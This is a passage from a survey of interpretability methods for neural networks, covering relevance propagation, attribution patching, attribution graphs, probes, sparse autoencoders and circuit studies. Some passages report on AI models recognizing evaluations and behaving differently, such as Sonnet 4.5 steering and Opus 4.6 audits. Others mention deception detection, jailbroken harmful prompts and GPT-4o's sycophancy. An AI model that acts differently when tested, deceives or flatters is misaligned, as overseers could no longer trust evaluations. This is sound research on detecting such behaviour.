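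A theorem of Euler's, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, makes the trouble with products easy to see. If multiplying all the inputs of a function by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^k$, the function has degree $k$, and

$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=k\,f(x).$$

A ReLU layer without biases has degree 1, so gradient times input conserves total relevance, but a product of two activations has degree 2, so the total doubles. For 3 × 4 = 12, each factor gets a score of 12, for a total of 24. This doubling happens at every gated MLP block, such as SwiGLU. Relevance that passed through all 32 MLP blocks of a 32-layer model would come out about four billion times too large.

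Normalization has the opposite problem. Doubling every number in the residual stream leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so the degree is 0 and the total relevance falls to zero. In practice, a small constant in the divisor preserves a little relevance, but *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) puts the loss at 99% with common settings. Softmax has no degree. It turns two scores of zero into two weights of one half, and no division of credit between the zeros can account for those weights.

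*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its fix is to run the model normally, record the attention weights and normalization divisors, and treat them as constants in the backward pass, which makes both operations linear. Smooth activation functions such as $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, are handled similarly, by holding $\sigma(x)$ constant. For the remaining products, the "half rule" divides the gradient by two, so in 3 × 4 = 12 each factor gets 6 of the 12.

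These repairs restore conservation, but only for a simplified copy of the model that agrees with the original on the given prompt. They also narrow what LRP can explain. In "Ada went home because she was tired", LRP with frozen attention can trace information from "Ada" to "she", but it can't explain why the head attended to "Ada".

Early implementations also skipped the MLP blocks entirely, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing methods ignored positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer the order of its tokens, and so violated conservation. Each new architecture can require additional LRP rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid writing these rules by applying LRP to the graph of elementary operations that training software already builds.

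### AttnLRP and the argument over tokens

To explain the attention weights too, Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP, which gives half of an attention head's relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. It passes the second half back through softmax using a linear approximation, with a leftover term absorbing any relevance not assigned to an input. It then splits the relevance that passes through softmax evenly between queries and keys.

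The AttnLRP paper tested its method by replacing tokens in order of relevance and recording the model's confidence, once starting with the most relevant tokens and once with the least relevant. A larger area between the two confidence curves means better relevance scores. On film reviews with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, AttnLRP reached 2.50, LRP with frozen attention 1.72, and integrated gradients 1.23. Gradient times input reached 0.12, hardly better than random scores. Since AttnLRP is essentially gradient times input with different rules for a few operations, nearly all of its advantage comes from those rules.

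On a vision transformer, a rule that favours positive contributions suppressed noise and raised the score of the frozen version from 2.53 to 6.06. Achtibat and colleagues saw no such noise in language models, so they left the rule out.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) challenged AttnLRP by comparing its scores with the effect of masking one token at a time. On short film reviews with BERT, an older and much smaller transformer, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for LRP with frozen attention. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both sets of reviews.

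They also found that AttnLRP can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, the factors get relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. To test this on real images, You and colleagues went back to MNIST and built two small attention networks without softmax that shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The two networks always gave the same answers, but their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79.

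Ordinary attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be reordered in exactly this way. The reordering could matter for linear attention, which Kimi K3 uses in most of its layers. Linear attention exists largely because software can do the multiplications in whichever order takes less compute.

But masking single tokens is an imperfect standard, because scores that add up to the output can't always match the effect of masking each token. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, for example, setting any factor to zero changes the result by 24, and three scores that add up to 24 can't all equal 24. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively instead, AttnLRP did slightly better than the frozen version on the short reviews and slightly worse on the long ones, so it remains unsettled which is better.

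### Testing a component by replacing it

Internal components are easier to test. A researcher can leave the text unchanged and replace a neuron's activation with its value on another ordinary prompt, or with its average over many prompts. The resulting combination of activations may still be one the model never produces by itself, but each replacement value is normal for that neuron. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) is an early example of applying LRP to internal components. It stopped the backward pass at the attention heads because the goal was to rank them.

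The standard experiment, activation patching, uses two matched prompts. The original might be "When Bob and Ann went to the shop, Bob gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Ann". In the other prompt, the names trade places. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations, then runs the original again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the other prompt. If $L$ is the score for "Ann" minus the score for "Bob", the effect of component $n$ is

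$$c(n)=L\big(\text{original, with }n\text{ replaced}\big)-L(\text{original}).$$

If replacing a component makes "Bob" much more likely, the component carries information about who should receive the book. But each component has to be tested in a separate run. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so testing every MLP neuron would take 458,752 runs per token position.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

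$$\hat c(n)=\big(n_{\text{other}}-n_{\text{original}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

If a neuron's activation would rise from 2 to 6 and the gradient is 0.5, the predicted change in $L$ is 2. The backward pass uses each layer's gradients to compute those of the layer below, so one pass gives the gradient for every component. The method needs only two forward passes besides this. But it assumes that $L$ changes linearly all the way from the original activation to its replacement. This assumption often fails in the residual stream, where the replaced values are large and also change the normalization divisor.

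### RelP

In *RelP* (August 2025), Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues kept this formula but replaced the gradient with the coefficient that LRP computes for the same component. This takes the same amount of computation, since only the backward pass changes. They compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Bob and Ann. The table shows the correlations for some of the models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

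| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the ordinary gradient contained almost no information about the real effects, while RelP predicted them very well. For attention outputs, RelP improved less on the gradient, and on GPT-2 Small it did slightly worse. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't freeze the attention weights in these experiments, and suggest that better rules for attention might help.

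The last two rows are less encouraging. Within the Qwen2 family, RelP's correlation for MLP outputs fell from 0.981 in the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.622 in the one with 7 billion. That is only one pair of models on one task, so size may not be the cause. Still, testing only the smaller model would have led to far too much confidence in RelP on the larger one, and even 7 billion parameters is small by current standards.

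### Two hundred neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, this time with frozen attention weights, on a subject-verb agreement task. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", even though another noun comes in between. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the result. The sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

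For the test, they kept the $k$ highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured the gap between the scores of the correct and the incorrect verb. If $m(C)$ is the gap with only the circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ the gap in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the gap with every neuron averaged, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

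For example, faithfulness would be 0.95 if the gap were 4.8 for the circuit, 5 for the full model and 1 for the averaged model. In the reverse test, they averaged only the circuit's neurons to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

About 200 neurons, less than one in two thousand of the model's MLP neurons, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The true fraction is even smaller, because a neuron selected at two token positions is counted twice. RelP found these neurons with one backward pass, while integrated gradients, configured to use ten, needed more neurons to do equally well.

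The attention heads kept working throughout, so these neurons are not the entire mechanism of agreement. But the claim that they are enough to preserve the behaviour when attention works is precise, and it could easily have failed on the held-out sentences. Claims about highlighted tokens are harder to test this way, because blanking out the rest of a document leaves unnatural text.

The size of the circuit surprised many researchers. They had commonly assumed that language models spread each concept over many neurons, so they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations using a large dictionary of features, and traced circuits through those features. The *RelP* experiments seemed to support this assumption. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the agreement behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

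Arora and colleagues attribute much of this gap to earlier researchers' choice of neurons. Those comparisons used the MLP block's output to the residual stream, after the block's last matrix has mixed the activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations just before that matrix, where the nonlinear function acts on each number separately and so gives each one a distinct role. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP as well, neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as those built from SAE features, and the neurons required no extra training and introduced no reconstruction error. Results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

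RelP's advantage depends on this level of detail. On a public benchmark for finding circuits among whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and the best version of ordinary attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.74 for random choices. The agreement task also suits the method unusually well, because it has two possible answers and a matched prompt for each sentence. Most behaviour that worries safety researchers has neither. The circuits stayed small when Arora and colleagues scored neurons without matched sentences, although they still used the pairs for evaluation.

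### Attribution graphs

A list of important neurons doesn't show how they work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) described a way to draw the connections and applied it to an 18-layer test model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

The method begins by training a replacement for the MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the replacement for matching the original outputs while keeping few features active. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts.

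For any one prompt, they therefore add back whatever the features missed, in the form of "error nodes", and freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. With everything else frozen, the direct effect of an active feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is linear:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

This has the same form as the 2015 contribution $a_iw_{ik}$, but $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active.

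Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They add up each node's influence over every route to the output, much as Walker and Ewetz did with sentences, and keep the most influential nodes. The default setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Finally, they group similar features by hand and test the groups by changing them in the original model.

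For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph showed one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that computed its last digit. When the researchers inverted the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Inverting the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but it gave 91. The two paths seem real, but this explanation of how the model computes the last digit doesn't fully account for the results.

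Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions of a change's effects were fairly good one layer later but much worse many layers later, because errors compounded. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its case studies come from those successes.

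It isn't clear that replacing neurons with learned features, which takes a lot of computation, is necessary. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, learned features did better than neurons on every measure. Arora and colleagues object that the neurons in that comparison were selected by how active they were rather than by how much they contributed to the answer. They repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, using ordinary neurons in Llama. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state, but changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer. Suppressing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital on most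 of 50 similar questions. The hand-picking weakens this as evidence about the whole circuit, but the effect of the single neuron is hard to dismiss.

Graphs built from neurons have no error nodes, which removes one gap in Anthropic's graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. Anthropic's graphs also show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, and a graph of a made-up answer won't show them unless the researcher already knows to add them.

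The largest gap comes from freezing attention. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered B. The graph linked the answer to a feature for text that follows a "B", but not to anything that explained how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. That step happened in the attention weights, which the method takes as given. Each weight depends on a pair of features, one at each of two positions, so the number of pairs to consider when explaining the weights grows with the square of the number of features.

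## Neuron visualization, probes, sparse dictionaries and circuits

When researchers label a group of neurons "Texas", they make a claim about what those neurons represent. Their evidence usually comes from inputs that strongly activate the neurons. With an image classifier, they can also construct such an input from scratch.

### Pictures that excite a neuron

Feature visualization starts from a noisy image and adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation $a_n(x)$ as far as possible:

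$$x^*=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert\le\rho}a_n(x).$$

The program repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step in its direction, $x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\partial a_n/\partial x$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Without the limit $\rho$ on the size of the image, the program could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the method in 2009 and tested it on data that included MNIST digits. On larger classifiers, plain gradient ascent tends to produce images that excite the neuron but look like noise to people. Later versions therefore shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. Researchers tuned these adjustments mostly on InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, and some of the images appeared to show recognizable features such as whiskers.

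*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how much such pictures help people. Crowd workers saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered nine ImageNet classifiers with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, some trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

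Workers chose correctly about 80% of the time when the example images were real photographs, and less often when they were synthetic. Neither larger networks nor more training data made neurons easier to understand, and the two newest architectures did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

The 80% figure overstates how well the workers could predict a neuron's responses, because the new photographs were the ones that excited the neuron most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply for workers shown real examples and almost to chance for those shown synthetic ones. Knowing what excites a neuron most told the workers little about how it behaves on other images.

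Feature visualization needs major changes to work on text, because the optimized embeddings generally don't correspond to any token. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_1+e_2-1)$ from a two-number embedding, and the model has only two tokens, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector of length 1 that excites the neuron most is about (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 0.41. But both real tokens give an activation of 0, so no single token can excite the neuron. A program can instead search over real tokens, swapping one at a time, but the result is often gibberish.

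Researchers therefore run the model on a large collection of text and look at the passages that activate a neuron most. This always gives readable examples, but they can mislead. AI Frontiers describes a 2021 study of BERT in which the top sentences for one neuron showed a compelling pattern, but on a different dataset the neuron responded most strongly to another kind of sentence. This "interpretability illusion" resembles the problem with the photographs, since in both cases people generalize from a few extreme examples.

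### Linear probes

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a network's activations. For a yes-or-no property and a layer's activations $h$, a linear probe computes

$$p(\text{yes}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the network. For ten digits, the probe has ten sets of weights and uses softmax instead of $\sigma$. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016 and tested them on MNIST and ImageNet networks. They found that linear probes could separate the classes more easily at deeper layers.

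A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, especially on MNIST. Logistic regression is a linear probe on the raw pixels, and it classifies more than 90% of the digits correctly. High probe accuracy on a hidden layer is therefore weak evidence that the network has computed something new.

Probes transferred to language models more easily than feature visualization did because they take activations as input, and activations are lists of numbers in both vision and language models. An old objection also still applies, that a probe can detect information the network never uses. For example, one neuron in a digit classifier might encode stroke thickness but have no effect on the final scores. A probe could predict thickness perfectly from that neuron, but changing the neuron's activation would not change any answer.

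The probe may also learn something other than the intended property. When researchers at Google DeepMind assembled harmful and harmless prompts to train a probe, they noticed that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. A probe could have separated the two sets by detecting question marks and still have shown excellent accuracy on similar prompts.

To find out whether a model uses a direction in its activations, researchers can change the activations along it. One simple method, steering, adds or subtracts the difference between the activations on two prompts:

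$$v=h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{real}},\qquad h'=h-\alpha v.$$

Anthropic applied this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic subtracted a vector representing awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, which Neel Nanda of DeepMind describes in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as something like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user".

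This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the activations changed the model's behavior. It still doesn't show that the model behaved as it would have outside a test, since subtracting a vector can have side effects. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

### More features than neurons

A probe can find only the features its labels describe. To find features without labels, researchers first need to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation for these neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space.

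Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1. Measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so the readout is correct. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1. After the ReLU, the readout still identifies the active features but gives each only half its true strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

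A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such features from the activations alone. In the TopK version, with $W_e$, $W_d$, $b$ and $c$ learned in training,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(h-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat h=W_dz+b,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of its input and sets the rest to zero, so the SAE must rebuild $h$ from at most $k$ columns of $W_d$, its dictionary. If the dictionary has a million columns and $k$ is 50, the SAE rebuilds each activation vector as a combination of at most 50 directions.

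Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed essentially this design in 2013, called it a k-sparse autoencoder, and tested it on MNIST. Their input was the image itself, so they could display each dictionary entry as a small picture. The entries looked like fragments of strokes when $k$ was large, and each had to cover more of a digit when $k$ was small.

In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. The method worked at this scale, but when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

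A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful. Researchers now often have a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activate it to different degrees. The model then uses the description to estimate the feature's activation on new passages. The interpretability score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the real activations.

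Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in 2025 that this score has a loophole. A dictionary could get an excellent average score by containing a huge number of features that each detect one particular pair of words, plus a few incomprehensible features that do nearly all the reconstruction. Weighting each feature by how often it is active fixes the problem in this example, because the incomprehensible features then dominate the average.

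The usual training penalties can encourage this kind of imbalance. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the average number of active features instead of a fixed $k$. Two features that are each active on 25% of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 50% and another that is never active. Smith and colleagues added a penalty on the square of each feature's frequency, which is larger for the second pair. This largely eliminated the very frequent features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

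### A test on harmful requests

The same DeepMind group tested whether SAEs were useful for a task that matters outside interpretability research, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features seemed likely to generalize better to unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. An ordinary probe can use any combination of the 3,584 numbers in Gemma's residual stream, so it has many ways to learn an accidental pattern.

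The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, text intended to get a model to ignore its safety training. These requests still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. Other prompts contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in the text. The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation, and 3,850 for a harder test with different source datasets, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks such as finding synonyms.

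The ordinary probe's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the harder test. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the harder test, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

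They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with probes on the original activations, these probes scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on the harder ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that helped probes generalize. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones.

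There are several possible explanations. The dictionary may have missed important features, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may also have represented accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, in which case using only a few features would not protect against the accidental ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because an SAE feature had exposed the problem with the question marks, and the ordinary probe also benefited when the researchers cleaned the data. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) used simpler methods to find such flaws, such as looking at the text that most activates a linear probe. In that study, SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

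Some objections to these tests have merit. A contributor to the discussion of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that using one layer for every task is unfair, since a concept may correspond to a few clean features at a different layer. Goodfire's *rakuten sae probes for pii detection* argues that the usual tests underestimate SAEs because the labels are accurate and the test data closely resembles the training data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has an interest in the answer. Its objection also applies poorly to DeepMind's experiment, because DeepMind deliberately made the test data differ from the training data, and this made the SAE probes look worse.

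### Dictionaries in 2026

The negative results concern properties researchers could already name. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Nanda says they are "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses, but work less well than probes and steering vectors for detecting or changing a known concept. Generating hypotheses is a smaller role than many researchers had hoped for, and success is much harder to measure because each discovery must be confirmed by other means.

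Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes early results on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a variant that works on a whole conversation turn instead of one token at a time.

Anthropic has also replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. If the functions are $V$ and $R$, they minimize

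$$\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2.$$

The objective is the same as the autoencoder's, except that a text replaces the list $z$. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. AI agents with access to the method did better than agents without it on a benchmark for investigating models deliberately made misaligned.

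Training rewards a description for helping the second model reconstruct the activation, not directly for being true. The two models could in principle develop misleading descriptions that still allow reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. They also found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the context implied it.

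*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a different technique, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words even if they don't appear in its output. Both techniques produce results that people can read without inspecting a long list of features, but neither explains how the model computes its answer.

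### From curve detectors to induction heads

The best-known early study of a circuit was in InceptionV1, where Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. They traced these curve detectors to earlier neurons that respond to short lines. A line detector excites a curve detector when its line lies along the matching part of the curve, and inhibits it when the line runs the wrong way. The group later built an artificial version by setting its weights by hand, and it also detected curves, which was unusually good evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

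The method of tracing a model's behaviour through its weights transferred to language models, although the findings about curves did not. Elhage and colleagues applied it to small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, and found induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later says "Ms" again. At "Okafor", an attention head in the first layer writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "Ms". At the second "Ms", the query of an induction head in the next layer matches this information, so the induction head attends to "Okafor" and raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token. The mechanism needs both heads, so a researcher who studied only one of them would miss it.

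In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found heads with this behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. For small models without MLP blocks, they had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for much of the model's ability to learn from its prompt. For larger models, the evidence that the heads play the same role was mostly correlational.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

The first serious attempt to study a circuit in a model of this class used a considerably larger one, Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The 7-billion-parameter version was unsuitable because it chose the correct letter only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, compared with 68% for the full model.

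They left aside how Chinchilla knows the right answer and studied how it turns that answer into a letter. Because all components add to the residual stream, the direct contribution of component $f$ to the final scores is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}W_Uf,$$

where RMS is the recorded normalization divisor and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the token scores. The researchers then subtracted the average contribution to A, B, C and D. If a component adds 3 to A and 1 to each of the others, for example, its net contribution to A is 1.5.

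Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks, but 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions. The researchers then used activation patching to replace the activations of all 45 at once with those from a question with a different answer. This recovered most of the accuracy for that question's answer, so the components did affect the output.

Some of the heads had fairly clear roles. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the matching letter, then raise that letter's score. Other components had less clear roles: some heads mostly attended to one fixed letter whatever the answer was, and most of the MLP blocks specialized in one or two letters.

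The researchers also studied what information the correct letter heads use, and found that they could compress the relevant queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points toward the corner for the correct answer. One natural interpretation is that the corners represent "first item", "second item" and so on.

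To test this, Lieberum and colleagues changed the format of the questions. Replacing line breaks with periods or semicolons, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference. But when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were shorter, which makes attention less concentrated. The heads apparently use both a general representation of position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D.

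With the numbers 1 to 4, the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute at all. But Chinchilla did badly on this version, so this result is weaker evidence about the explanation than the result for random letters. AI Frontiers describes the study as a months-long effort whose components did worse after the format changed "just slightly". That is fair for the random letters, though the explanation still held after several other changes.

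The methods needed little adaptation for a model hundreds of times larger than the GPT-2 used in earlier circuit studies, but they explained only the last steps, and those only partially. Lieberum and colleagues doubted, for example, that they could predict the heads' behaviour on a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D, whereas the artificial curve detector had passed a much stricter test.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses features from a sparse dictionary to study how a suggestion of harm changes a model's answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The researchers found that harm-detecting features on the key side of attention interacted with a refusal feature on the query side and drew attention away from the correct option.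 Suppressing that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The experiment covers part of what attribution graphs leave out when they freeze attention, but only for a narrow task with one-letter answers.

### The argument over reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that we should expect partial explanations at best, because large neural networks are complex systems whose behaviour emerges from countless weak interactions. In their view, researchers shouldn't try to explain a language model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule.

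They also argue from compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can work only with a short explanation. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, it should be possible to build a vastly smaller model that does the same. Any explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave things out, and these will tend to be rare cases, where many of the risks are.

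The argument is convincing against a short explanation of an entire model, but weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, because the remaining weights can serve the model's other behaviours. Roughly 200 neurons support verb agreement in Llama, but that doesn't imply that the others are wasted. The point about rare cases is harder to dismiss, because the account of Chinchilla's heads worked for ordinary labels but failed for unusual ones, and safety researchers need explanations that hold in unusual situations.

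Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach they call top-down. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than their organization. In practice, this approach closely resembles probing and steering.

Christopher Potts of Stanford answers such doubts more generally in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living organisms, and biologists haven't given up on those. He also gives examples of analysis that led to better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used an attribution method to find a better ImageNet classifier, and induction heads later influenced the design of language models that process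 text without standard attention.

Being able to inspect and rerun a system is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists. Potts grants that current approaches may be the wrong ones and that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the causes without studying any circuits. If Potts had to assess a model's risks himself, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

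The work on Sonnet 4.5 came soon afterwards and is a partial answer, since researchers used the model's activations to repair a test that had failed, but they did so without reverse engineering. This example was central to Google DeepMind's explanation of why its interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to working on problems that matter for safety, starting with the simplest method that might work.

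Part of the reason was technical. SAE reconstructions still had substantial errors that showed no sign of going away. When a researcher removes one component of a model, later components can compensate, so the experiment understates what the removed component normally does. And the behaviour that now interests safety researchers often involves long reasoning and many actions in a complicated environment, which is very different from choosing among four letters.

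The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong things. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between an SAE's sparsity and its reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for the SAE to be useful. It learned more from practical tests such as the one on harmful requests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that practical tests can mislead too. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and miss real deception.

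DeepMind still regards full reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several. Anthropic was more committed to it in 2025. Its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published before Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, said that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. It called interpretability one of the company's "highest-risk, highest-reward investments" and suggested that AI might eventually help with the work.

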